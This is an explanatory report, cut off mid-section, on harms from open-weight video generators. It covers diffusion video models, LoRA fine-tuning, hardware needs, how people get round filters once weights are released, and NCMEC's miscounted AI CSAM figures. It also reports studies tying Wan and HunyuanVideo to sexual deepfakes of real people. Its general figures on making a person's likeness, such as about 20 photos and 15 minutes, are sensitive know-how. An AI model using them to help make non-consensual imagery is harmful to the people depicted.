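# Harms from Open-Weight Video Generators: What Has Happened and What Is Still Forecast

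## What open-weight video generators are and what open release changes

A video generator is an AI model that makes new video from a text prompt, a picture or another video. It is open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer tuned in training. A closed model, such as Google's Gemini Omni, stays on its owner's servers. The public uses it through a website or a programming interface (an API), where the owner can filter requests and keep logs. Releasing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source. For example, Alibaba published the weights of its Wan 2.2 model, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry records no description of the training data.

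Most of the worry about these models concerns deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. They include non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual imagery of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, and AI CSAM, which is child sexual abuse material made wholly or partly with AI. People can also use deepfakes for political disinformation and for fraud, such as posing as a relative or an executive on a call. Other tools, which work differently from video generators, can also produce deepfake videos.

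### How a video generator works

Nearly all current video generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to real clips and trains a neural network to remove it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a similar process for still images. One common method computes the noisy clip as (1 − t)·x + t·ε, where x is the real clip, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy clip, the value of t and a description of the clip, and learns which direction leads back to x. To make a new video from a description, the software starts with fresh noise at t = 1 and lowers t to 0 in steps, running the network at each step. Because the starting noise contains no real clip, the result is new footage that fits the description.

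The early denoising steps set a clip's layout, and the later steps fill in the detail. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 divides these steps between two networks: according to its download page, Wan-AI's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B*, one network of about 14 billion parameters handles the noisy early steps and a second handles the rest. A generator's network works on a compressed code because a clip has far too many raw pixels to process directly. In H3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company MiniMax, the encoder shrinks height and width sixteenfold and time fourfold. The network processes a clip's frames together, which helps keep a face or a room consistent from one moment to the next but takes much more memory than generating a still image.

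In image-to-video mode, the user supplies a photograph as the first frame and the model generates the frames that follow. This mode probably matters more than text prompting for assessing harms, because one ordinary photo of a real person supplies the likeness.

Older techniques do less than video generators. A face swap replaces the face in existing footage, so the body, room and movement come from a real recording. Lip-syncing changes only the mouth, to fit a new soundtrack. Voice cloning imitates a speaker from a sample of their speech and involves no picture. Journalists and police often call all of these "deepfakes", and many of the best-known fraud and election cases involve one of them. Those cases provide little evidence about open-weight video generators.

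One downloadable model can now do work that once took three separate tools, so the line between those tools is getting harder to draw. The makers of ComfyUI, a free program for running image and video models at home, say H3 can carry a subject, a movement or a voice from reference files into a new clip and generate the sound in the same pass.

### The main families and the hardware they need

In October 2025, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month (*Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). They found ten model families from eight developers. The table lists the six that come up most often and H3, which appeared after their search. "Memory" means graphics card memory, which is usually the scarcest resource; a high-end gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes (GB).

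| Family | Developer | Open weights since | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | Stability AI | November 2023 | A gaming card, with memory-saving settings |
| CogVideoX | Zhipu AI | August 2024 | A gaming card, with memory-saving settings |
| Mochi 1 | Genmo | October 2024 | About 60 GB at launch |
| LTX-Video | Lightricks | November 2024; LTX-2.5 in August 2026 | A gaming card for the first version |
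| HunyuanVideo | Tencent | December 2024 | About 60 GB at launch for 720p |
| Wan 2.x | Alibaba | February 2025 (2.1); July 2025 (2.2) | 80 GB for the large 2.2 model, 24 GB for the small one |
| H3 | MiniMax | August 2026 | 123.6 GB in full, 42.5 GB compressed |

The figures in the last column are a weaker barrier than they look. Alibaba released a smaller Wan 2.2 alongside the large one, and according to Wan-AI's *Wan2.2 TI2V 5B* (2025) page, it can run on a single gaming card, the RTX 4090. Making five seconds of video on that card takes up to nine minutes. H3 was shrunk after training. ComfyUI's engineers found that a lookup table could replace about 40% of the parameters, and they stored the rest at lower numerical precision, a step called quantization. Together these changes cut the footprint by two thirds. The engineers say H3 can run on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, by moving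 data in and out of the card's memory as needed. They give no running time for that setup, and it is likely to be slow.

### Which open models are strongest, and how far behind they are

Alibaba has not released the weights for versions of its Wan video generator after 2.2, although many web pages describe the later versions as open. Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) reports a check of all 33 of Alibaba's official Wan repositories on 20 August 2026, which found no version number above 2.2 and no published weights for versions 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 or 3.0. Atlas Cloud sells access to hosted models and so has an interest in that answer, but The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn* and eWeek's *Alibaba's Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* also describe the Wan 3.0 weights as closed. Alibaba still releases specialised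 models. One of them, from 7 August 2026, animates a character from a reference video, which is closer to impersonation than most of what a general video generator does.

The strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026 is H3. MiniMax launched it as a hosted service on 31 July and published the weights on 3 August, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026). Comparing it with closed models means relying on ranking sites, where visitors choose between two clips and the site turns their votes into Elo scores, like those used in chess. A 100-point lead means the higher-rated model wins about 64% of pairings.

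Before MiniMax's H3, the best open video generators scored well below the best closed ones. In a version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from around May 2026, the best open model scored 976 and the two leading closed models 1,211, so the open model would win roughly one pairing in five. H3 nearly closed the gap for a while. On the same company's *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from August, it scored 1,184 against the leader's 1,191, a difference within the margin of error. It also took first place for video editing, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. On 1 December 2026, another site's text-to-video ranking, Arena (2026), had H3 eleventh with 1,456 points, 85 behind Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so H3 would win about 38% of pairings against that model. The sites use different voters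 and prompts, so their scores cannot be combined into a single trend, but in all the rankings since August the best open model is fairly close to the best closed one.

MiniMax held back two parts of the H3 system: the module that raises the resolution to 2K, and the one that rewrites a user's prompt and reference files into a form the model handles well. MiniMax's model card describes the second as critical to the quality of the result. If voters saw clips from the full hosted system, the downloadable version is somewhat worse than its rank suggests. The narrow gap between open and closed models also depends on one company's decision to publish, because H3 is well ahead of nearly everything else that is open. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* puts it at 1,159 and the best LTX-2.5 model at 939. The only model between them, from Pika, also has H3 in its name.

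The older families in the table are now far weaker than the newest models. Of the 51 models on Arena's December list, HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranks 41st, the large Wan 2.2 45th and Mochi 1 last. Most of the evidence on misuse dates from 2025 and concerns models of that generation, so it may understate what people can do with a model like H3, which has been out for only four months.

### What changes once the weights are out

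Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can delete the official page but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Alibaba Cloud counted more than 5.4 million downloads of its Wan 2.1 models by the time Wan 2.2 came out, and the newsletter AI Central later put the combined total for both versions at over 30 million. One user or automated system may download the same file many times, so these figures don't show how many people have the models. When Alibaba stopped publishing its flagship weights, everyone who had Wan 2.2 kept it. Kamachee and colleagues also found a website that archives models from Civitai, another large model-sharing site, so that they stay available if Civitai removes them.

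Once a model's weights are released, users can turn off any filter that sits outside them. When Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, it included a classifier to block sexual images and a licence restricting use. Kamachee and colleagues note that anyone running the model locally could trivially switch off the classifier, and that the licence was effectively unenforceable. Safeguards built into the weights are harder to remove, as a later section discusses. MiniMax requires people in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea to apply for permission before using the weights of its H3 model, yet it offers the API worldwide. In its *Q&A About License*, MiniMax says its main concern is "the ability to control compliance after open weights leave our infrastructure". It also has commercial reasons, including a copyright dispute with Hollywood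 studios. MiniMax says it can enforce protections on its own servers, including those against misuse involving minors, but concedes that it is much harder to give the same assurance for downloaded weights. One commenter on that page objected that nothing stops people in the restricted places from downloading the files, and that only companies would comply.

When people run an open-weight video generator on their own computers, the developer has no record of what they make. If they rent a hosted copy from another company, that company may have logs, but the developer does not. A company that runs a closed service can search its records when police ask who made a clip, and it can ban the account. The lack of developer records affects research as much as policing. Nobody can count what people make with Wan 2.2, so researchers have to estimate its use from indirect evidence such as downloads,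 search results and the videos that surface.

Anyone can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it gets better at a subject, a style or a particular face. Updating every weight is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the cost by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction. For a large grid of numbers W in the model, the user trains two thin grids, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers, while B and A with a thickness ("rank") of 16 hold 160,000 between them, or 0.64% as many. The user can save the correction as a small add-on file, also called a LoRA, that other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model.

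Hawkins and colleagues studied how people fine-tune image models. They found that someone could make a LoRA of a given person with as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. They also identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people. Training on video clips takes more memory and time, so these figures don't apply directly to video. But a user of a recent video model may not need a LoRA to reproduce a person's likeness. H3, for example, accepts up to nine reference images with a single prompt. In that case, fine-tuning matters mainly for teaching a model to produce kinds of content that its developer left out or tried to suppress.

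### From developer to user

Kamachee and colleagues describe the path from a released model to a finished deepfake as a supply chain. It begins with only eight developers, who made the ten model families the researchers found. Model-sharing sites then host models and add-ons for download. The researchers name Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub, and consider Civitai by far the most prominent for models that specialise in sexual content.

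After release, modifiers compress or fine-tune a model and upload the result, which others may modify again. Modifiers work fast. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Community Quants* (2026) lists four repositories of compressed versions made by outsiders within about a day of the H3 release. Makers of AI pornography took up Wan 2.1 about as quickly, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. Nobody has counted the modifiers. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024, but one person can make hundreds, and the figure includes LoRAs for image models.

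Some modified models end up inside apps, including nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a sexual image or video. Kamachee and colleagues estimate that there are dozens of these apps. Customers need no technical skill and may never learn which model an app uses. The only indication of how many people use such services is old and rough. Kamachee and colleagues cite a figure from the analysis firm Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That was before any of the video model families in the table existed, and not all visitors necessarily made an image or video. People with some technical skill can skip the apps and download a model from a sharing site, in which case the only companies involved are the model's developer and the site.

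## How to judge whether a harm has happened and which tool made it

Because the word "deepfake" covers so many techniques, and few news stories name the program behind a fake, anyone who wants to know what open-weight video generators have done so far has to sort the cases first. Five questions do most of that work:

1. Is there an identifiable victim or loss?
2. How many cases are there, and who counted them?
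3. Was the medium generated video, or was it a still, a voice, a face swap or edited footage?
4. Has anyone identified the tool?
5. Would the harm have happened anyway?

There is little point in asking which model made a video before establishing that the video exists and that it harmed someone.

To count as a harm rather than a warning, a case must have a victim or a loss, but the victim's name need not be public. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page, more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM came to light in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This is firm evidence of harm, even though outsiders cannot know who the children are.

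A count of harms should state what was counted and who counted it. Victims, files, reports and incidents are different units, and a single incident can involve thousands of files. An analyst who has looked at each file also produces a better count than a company that tallies news stories.

Checking whether a case involved generated video rules out more cases than one might expect. The impersonation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which Fortune (2025) covered as a deepfake scam, used a cloned voice. After a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026, people circulated real footage of the event that had been edited with AI to enhance it, according to *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. Fraud statistics also combine different media. In a breakdown of 2025 "deepfake fraud" from ASIS International, a security-industry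 association, 28.1% was manipulated live video during identity checks, 17.6% was real-time face swaps and 11.9% was forged documents. The models in the previous section probably produced little of even the live video, since one like the small Wan 2.2 is far too slow for a live check.

Identifying the tool means naming the model, not just the app. A nudify app may run an open-weight model, a closed model accessed through an API, or a model its owner built.

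The last question is about marginal uplift, the harm that occurs with open release minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Suppose 100 people use an open-weight model to make sexual clips of classmates, and 70 of them would otherwise have used a closed app or a face swap to do the same damage. The uplift is 30 cases. Attribution alone cannot establish this number, because all 100 people did use an open-weight model. Uplift is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release.

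### Grades for occurrence and attribution

The first three questions lead to an occurrence grade. There are four:

- *Recorded at scale*: people who examined the material or dealt with the victims have counted hundreds of cases or more. AI CSAM as a whole meets this standard. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos as child sexual abuse material over two years, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.
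- *Recorded in isolated cases*: there are confirmed cases, but no sound count reaches the hundreds. In July 2026 Resemble AI described an AI-generated campaign ad in which a New York politician, Bruce Blakeman, showed a synthetic Governor Kathy Hochul. Taken alone, one such ad supports this grade and no higher.
- *Shown possible*: someone has demonstrated the capability, without a known victim. ComfyUI's account of H3 carrying a subject or a voice from reference files into a new clip belongs here. It makes home-made impersonation look feasible and leaves open whether anyone has done it.
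- *Forecast only*: someone predicts the harm and has neither a demonstration nor a case. ASIS International relays a prediction that document deepfakes would multiply fortyfold in 2026. The forgeries already in the 2025 figures deserve a higher grade, but the fortyfold growth does not.

The threshold of "hundreds" is a judgement, and a harm near it could reasonably be graded either way. A grade also applies only to the medium that was counted. The IWF total above combines still images and video, so it is not enough by itself to show that abuse video exists at scale.

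The fourth question leads to an attribution grade:

- *Open-weight tool identified*: direct evidence, such as model files and finished clips on a suspect's computer, ties the material to a particular downloadable model. A lawsuit may produce an example. According to Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, plaintiffs allege that people used tools from SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and from Stability AI to make sexual images of them as children. To earn this grade, the evidence would have to show that a downloaded Stability model made the images. The case would still concern images and not video.
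- *Open-weight tool inferred*: the evidence is circumstantial. For example, an investigator may reason that the large closed services refuse to make explicit video, so an explicit clip of a real person probably came from an open-weight model.
- *Tool unknown*: nobody has established what made the material, or the reports do not say. Most deepfake scams that reach the news fall here.
- *Other tool identified*: the evidence points to a closed service, a face-swap program or a voice cloner. In May 2026 Resemble AI covered the exposure of Haotian AI, a real-time deepfake program that scammers used.

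The two grades are independent. A harm can be recorded in many cases without anyone knowing which tool was used, and a laboratory demonstration can use a fully identified model but have no victim.

### A counting error worked through: NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

The best-known count in this field was badly wrong, and the error shows why it matters what is being counted. In July 2025 the New York Times published "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Its main evidence was the 485,000 AI-related reports NCMEC had received in six months, against 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000, or 78%. The Times ran a correction a day later noting that the figure included attempts to create material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, but the correction did not address the larger problem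 with the count.

In January 2026 Bloomberg asked Amazon what the reports contained, and a spokesperson said that none of them concerned AI-generated material (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, republished in Malaysia by The Star). Amazon had scanned data it planned to train its models on, and an automatic tool had matched files against a database of known abuse images of real children. The same day Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explained the mix-up in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The CyberTipline form had one checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for new AI-made images, for text prompts, for old abuse images that users uploaded to a chatbot, and for old images in training data. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding the form, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter, and that Amazon's reports had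 not even included the files.

By then the misreading had spread. Pfefferkorn found it in a press release for a Senate bill, and trade articles such as HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* had described the mid-year jump as a surge in "AI-generated exploitation".

NCMEC published its full-year total, with a breakdown, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) on 31 March. It later revised its web page to drop Amazon's reports. The table gives both versions.

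| What the 2025 reports concerned | March 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, no actionable information | 1.1 million | removed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users altering or engaging with a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
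| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, role unclear | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total as NCMEC states it | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

The rows in the March version add up to about 1.43 million, some 70,000 short of the stated total. The "unclear" row later grew by about 67,000, so NCMEC probably added the missing reports there.

Amazon's own explanation also needed correcting. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 training-data reports as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false positives. Most of the "AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material" in the original headline figure therefore involved neither AI-generated material nor abuse material.

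The right replacement for the 1.5 million figure depends on the question. The narrowest category, users generating or possessing AI CSAM, has just over 7,000 reports, about 0.5% of the original total. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM, which is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. The 145,000, four fifths of that sum, are reports of people putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a written request, and they do not show how often the tool produced a new image.

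AI CSAM is still recorded at scale. NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved in more than 200,000 reports, and some of those may concern newly made material. Its staff also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them in had flagged just over 11,000. Those figures count files over three years, so they can't be compared with 7,000 reports in one year, but they suggest that companies miss or fail to flag most of the AI material they pass on. The growth in reports, however, drops from 22-fold (67,000 to 1.5 million) to sixfold (67,000 to 400,000). Even the sixfold figure is doubtful, because Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If it ticked the same box then, nearly half of the 2024 baseline has the same defect.

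The larger number kept circulating after the correction. A month after Bloomberg's story, a forum user, SheltieLover (2026), in *The AI child exploitation crisis is here*, shared an NBC News passage that gave "over a million" AI-related reports for January to September 2025 without mentioning Amazon's part in them. NCMEC's annual report still opens its AI section with 1.5 million, though it explains Amazon's share in the next sentence. Later coverage is more careful. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*, from November 2026, uses the lower total and warns that the number of reports is not the number of victims or images. It also repeats a calculation by Childlight, a child-safety institute, that reports had risen more than 8,400% since 2023. Part of that rise must come from a change in reporting, because NCMEC added the option to flag AI files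 only in October 2023.

The categories provide very little evidence about open-weight video generators, because none separates video from still images or records which model a person used.

### Why closed tools get named more often

Closed services leave records that can identify the tool behind a harm. xAI, the company behind Grok, said in a 2026 lawsuit against one of its users that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and made over 73,000 reports to NCMEC that year, according to Resemble AI. Techdirt noted in July that police had arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases because of reports from X, the social network that hosts it.

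Watermarks have a similar effect. Amazon's image models put an invisible mark in every picture they make, and Amazon offers a tool to check for it. In July 2026, Resemble AI described a fake picture that investigators could expose because its generator had marked it. Developers can add watermarks to open-weight models too, but if separate code applies the mark, anyone who runs the model at home can delete that code. Identifying the tool does not always identify the person who used it. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes British investigations into Grok images that were hampered by anonymous accounts, limited platform data and national borders.

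Local use leaves no company logs, so it seldom shows up in NCMEC's CyberTipline. Companies filed 21,181,300 CyberTipline reports in 2025 and the public filed 170,193, so more than 99% of reports came from firms looking at their own services. A locally made clip can show up in those firms' reports only when its maker uploads or sends it somewhere, and the platform that receives it has no direct way to tell which model made it.

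Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 1,000 abusive clips with closed services and 1,000 with open-weight models. If investigators identify the tool in 60% of the closed cases and 5% of the open-weight ones, they will attribute 600 clips to closed services and 50 to open-weight models. Open-weight models would then appear to account for 8% of the attributed cases, when their true share is half. Correcting the record requires both identification rates, and nobody has measured either. Because the record understates the open-weight share by an unknown amount, the bias cannot justify multiplying the open-weight count by an assumed factor.

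The "inferred" grade is also biased the other way, towards blaming open-weight models. Investigators usually assume that closed services refuse sexual requests, but Grok's output of sexualised pictures of real people showed that a large closed service may not. Investigators who reason by elimination would have blamed some of those pictures on open-weight models. Counts of available tools can mislead in a similar way. Researchers can count the downloadable add-ons that depict real people, as Hawkins and colleagues did for image models, but the count shows only that people had the means to make abusive images or clips, not how many they made.

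### What a tally of news stories can show

Resemble AI's count for the first half of 2026 has most of these problems. Its researchers examined 1,760 news reports and found 821 separate deepfake attacks. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that Grok accounted for 87% of the AI-generated files connected to those attacks, but the rest of its headline links Grok to "most of them", meaning the attacks. The 87% is a share of files, so it doesn't show what share of the attacks involved Grok.

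One episode accounts for most of the roughly 3.46 million files that Riverfront Times reports. The outlet cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made approximately 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year. If Resemble AI recorded that episode as one attack, one of its 821 entries supplied 87% of the files. Those images were also stills, not video. According to Begeek's *Grok* (2026), 137 of the 821 attacks, or one in six, were sexual, and that share does not depend on how many images each attack produced.

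The percentage also leaves out every file that researchers could not trace to a specific tool. Clips from open-weight models are the hardest to trace, so many of them are probably missing from the calculation. The 87% is therefore compatible with open-weight models producing either a small or a large share of all deepfakes.

The tally still shows that journalists found several hundred distinct incidents in six months, and it gives a rough idea of their targets. It can also indicate a trend if the method stays the same. *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone’s Problem*, company text on the site of the radio station KBEW 98 Country, gives 1,567 incidents for 2025, drawn from 3,253 stories. That is about 784 per half-year, so the count of attacks rose by roughly 5% in early 2026, which is far less alarming than the file count. Both periods had about two stories per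 incident, and an incident with no story could not enter the database. That must exclude most private abuse, since victims of intimate deepfakes often have good reason to avoid the press. Resemble AI also sells protection against deepfakes, so it has an interest in large numbers.

### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents have no product to sell, but they draw on much the same news. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), shows how loose the selection can be. The underlying article reports experts' warnings that AI-enabled scams will surge. The monitor's stated reason for including it is the article's general statement that scammers use AI to seem more believable. The summary covers texts,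 emails, audio and video together and names no victim, particular scam or tool. Under the five questions, the predicted surge is forecast only and the tool is unknown, but a simple count of entries would include it as an incident.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Each entry has fields for the alleged developer and alleged deployer of the system. In deepfake cases, the editors often have to list the developer as unknown because the news reports do not name one. The AIAAIC Repository, which is also public and takes submissions, has fields for the system and its developer and has the same problem.

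These databases are good for finding cases and checking whether a kind of harm has occurred. They are much less reliable for estimating how often it occurs, because their contents depend on press attention, and even less reliable for identifying which tool was used. Finding almost no entries for Wan or HunyuanVideo would be poor evidence that nobody had misused them.

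## Sexual deepfake videos of adults, bullying and extortion

Sexual deepfakes are easier to study than most other misuse of video generators because many of the people who make them trade models, requests and finished clips on public sites. Researchers can count what they find there instead of relying on news reports. The best counts are of deepfakes of adults. There is much less evidence on bullying and extortion, and most of it involves still images.

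### The precedent in still images

Open-weight image models had a similar problem earlier. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 image models of real people tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads in total. They also checked 15,349 versions of two open-weight image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and identified 2,083 made to depict a real person. Of these, 96% depicted women.

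Fewer than 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had the tag "nude". The tags probably understate sexual use, since Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people and uploaders had good reason to avoid those tags. Download counts don't show what people made with the models.

Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and in December 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai were for making deepfakes. So within months, a better open-weight model had attracted people who make deepfakes. A few of them uploaded a large share of the models, including one user who uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models.

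### The first days of Wan 2.1

Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1 in February 2025. Within roughly 24 hours, hobbyists had shared dozens of short pornographic clips made with it, according to 404 Media, and someone had already trained a LoRA to generate sexual content with it. Users in a separate community devoted to nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) were enthusiastic about the new model and compared it with Tencent's HunyuanVideo, which was about three months old and already popular there.

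This is good evidence that people used Wan for pornography almost immediately. It is weaker evidence that they used it for NCII, because the clips from the first community may not have shown real people, and users in the second were discussing what the model could do.

### Which models people use for sexual video

Kamachee and colleagues made the main attempt to measure this, using data they collected in November 2025. They checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups and found that most gave no usable counts. They chose six Reddit forums, Civitai, and the site that archives Civitai's models. Three of the forums were for general AI art and video and three were for sexual content, and each had over 100,000 members.

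The researchers searched for the name of each of their ten model families and counted the hits in sexual and other content separately. On Reddit, Wan 2.x had 40.08% of the sexual hits for the ten families and 15.79% of the other hits. The ratio of the first share to the second is 2.54, and a ratio above 1 means that a family is over-represented in sexual content.

Each cell below shows a family's percentage share of other content, then of sexual content, with the ratio in brackets.

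| Family | Reddit search hits | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8 / 40.1 (2.54) | 41.2 / 62.0 (1.50) | 90.6 / 94.1 (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0 / 45.5 (1.90) | 8.8 / 7.8 (0.89) | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7 / 6.0 (0.70) | 23.7 / 15.9 (0.67) | 3.3 / 4.9 (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 10.9 / 0.5 (0.04) | 2.5 / 5.9 (2.33) | 6.1 / 1.0 (0.17) |
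| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1 / 4.7 (0.46) | no data | no data |
| CogVideoX | 7.9 / 0.6 (0.08) | 0.8 / 0.7 (0.85) | under 0.1 / under 0.1 (0.61) |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7 / 2.3 (0.30) | 5.6 / 4.0 (0.71) | no data |
| Cosmos | 6.0 / 0.1 (0.01) | 3.7 / 3.0 (0.83) | no data |
| SeedVR2 | 4.7 / 0.0 (0.00) | 0.2 / 0.1 (0.82) | no data |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4 / 0.2 (0.05) | 13.6 / 0.7 (0.05) | no data |

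Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use the Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video families disproportionately for sexual content. The table firmly supports this only for Wan, whose ratio is above 1 on all three measures. Wan's ratio for videos is 1.04, close to the maximum possible of 1.10, because Wan accounts for 90.6% of the other videos. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video are each above 1 on one measure and below it on two. LTX-Video's 2.33 is calculated from small shares, and its ratio on Reddit is 0.04.

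Stable Video Diffusion has the largest share of sexual hits on Reddit, at 45.5%, ahead of Wan. It had been out for two years when the researchers searched, and Wan for nine months, so older posts may explain some of the difference. Stable Video Diffusion is slightly under-represented among models for download.

Searching by name can also return false hits, because some of the names are ordinary words. A mochi is a Japanese rice cake, which might explain why Mochi 1 appears to have 13.6% of the non-sexual models and hardly any of the sexual ones. False hits for one family lower every other family's share. If all the Mochi hits were false, Wan's ratio for models would fall from 1.50 to about 1.31, so the finding about Wan would still hold.

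A footnote in the paper comparing open models with Grok gives a second set of Reddit ratios, with Wan at 1.39 and Stable Video Diffusion at 1.04. Both figures are about 55% of those in the table. Dividing the raw numbers of hits instead of the shares would produce this difference if there were 55 sexual hits for every 100 others, and would leave the order of the models unchanged.

The largest limitation is that the researchers counted sexual content rather than NCII, and a pornographic clip of an invented adult has no victim. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the two go together, because searching for NCII itself raises legal and ethical problems. They considered whether some models might mainly produce cartoons, but saw no sign of that in these ten families. Their figures show which open-weight models are popular for pornography, but not how many real people appear in it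 or how these models compare with closed services, which fall outside the ten.

### Evidence from the abusive clips themselves

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a later study, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) counted NCII directly. They collected 3,661 threads from an anonymous message board where people request sexual deepfakes and others fulfil the requests. In the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they found 24,105 items (15,902 images and 8,203 videos). They used software to sort the images. They checked a random sample of 200 videos by hand, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all 8,203. A few of those will be errors, but the total is far above the "hundreds" required for the top occurrence grade.

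To identify the model that made each video, they ran a commercial detector from the company Hive on five random frames and accepted the model it detected in most of them. The detector attributed almost three quarters of the videos to two open-weight families, Wan (66.5%) and HunyuanVideo (7.3%).

That number is uncertain. Earlier research rated Hive's detector best at telling AI images from real ones, but naming the model that made them is harder, especially from single frames of a video. Some of the "Wan" clips could also come from later versions of Wan, whose weights Alibaba has not released. However, the most common clips lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and Wan 2.1 by default produces 81 frames at 16 frames a second, or 5.06 seconds, so many of the "Wan" clips probably came from the open versions. Users also shared a guide to running Wan 2.1 on home computers.

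404 Media's earlier investigation, *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*, instead reports that most such videos came from mainstream tools belonging to well-funded companies, which had failed to block sexual requests. Free downloadable models came second and needed more skill. The journalists gave no count and looked at different communities. Both accounts could be right if open-weight models overtook closed ones as they improved. Technically minded users may also gather on the board that Cui and colleagues chose, while everyone else pays for an app. The 66.5% figure should therefore not be applied to NCII video in general.

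Cui and colleagues classified 60.3% of the videos and 53.5% of the images as showing non-celebrities, using a method that was right for 88 of 100 test images. They compare their overall figure of 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift towards private individuals. Part of that shift comes from where researchers looked, because a leading site in the earlier work allowed only celebrities as targets. The new figure is still important because it covers a place with no such rule.

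The technology helps explain why private people appear more often in video. Making a LoRA of a particular person takes a couple of dozen good pictures, which are easy to find for an actress and harder for a colleague, while image-to-video generation requires only one. On the board, the detector attributed 61.0% of celebrity videos and 70.7% of non-celebrity videos to Wan. That gap was fairly small compared with the one among images, where SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model with many celebrity LoRAs, accounted for a higher share of celebrity images (36.4%) than of the rest (18.2%).

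### Who makes the clips, who asks for them and who pays

Most people on the board did not make anything. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests, three quarters of them for people who were not celebrities. About 23% received a matching reply in the same thread. The true proportion is probably higher, because the face recognition used for matching would miss unclear faces.

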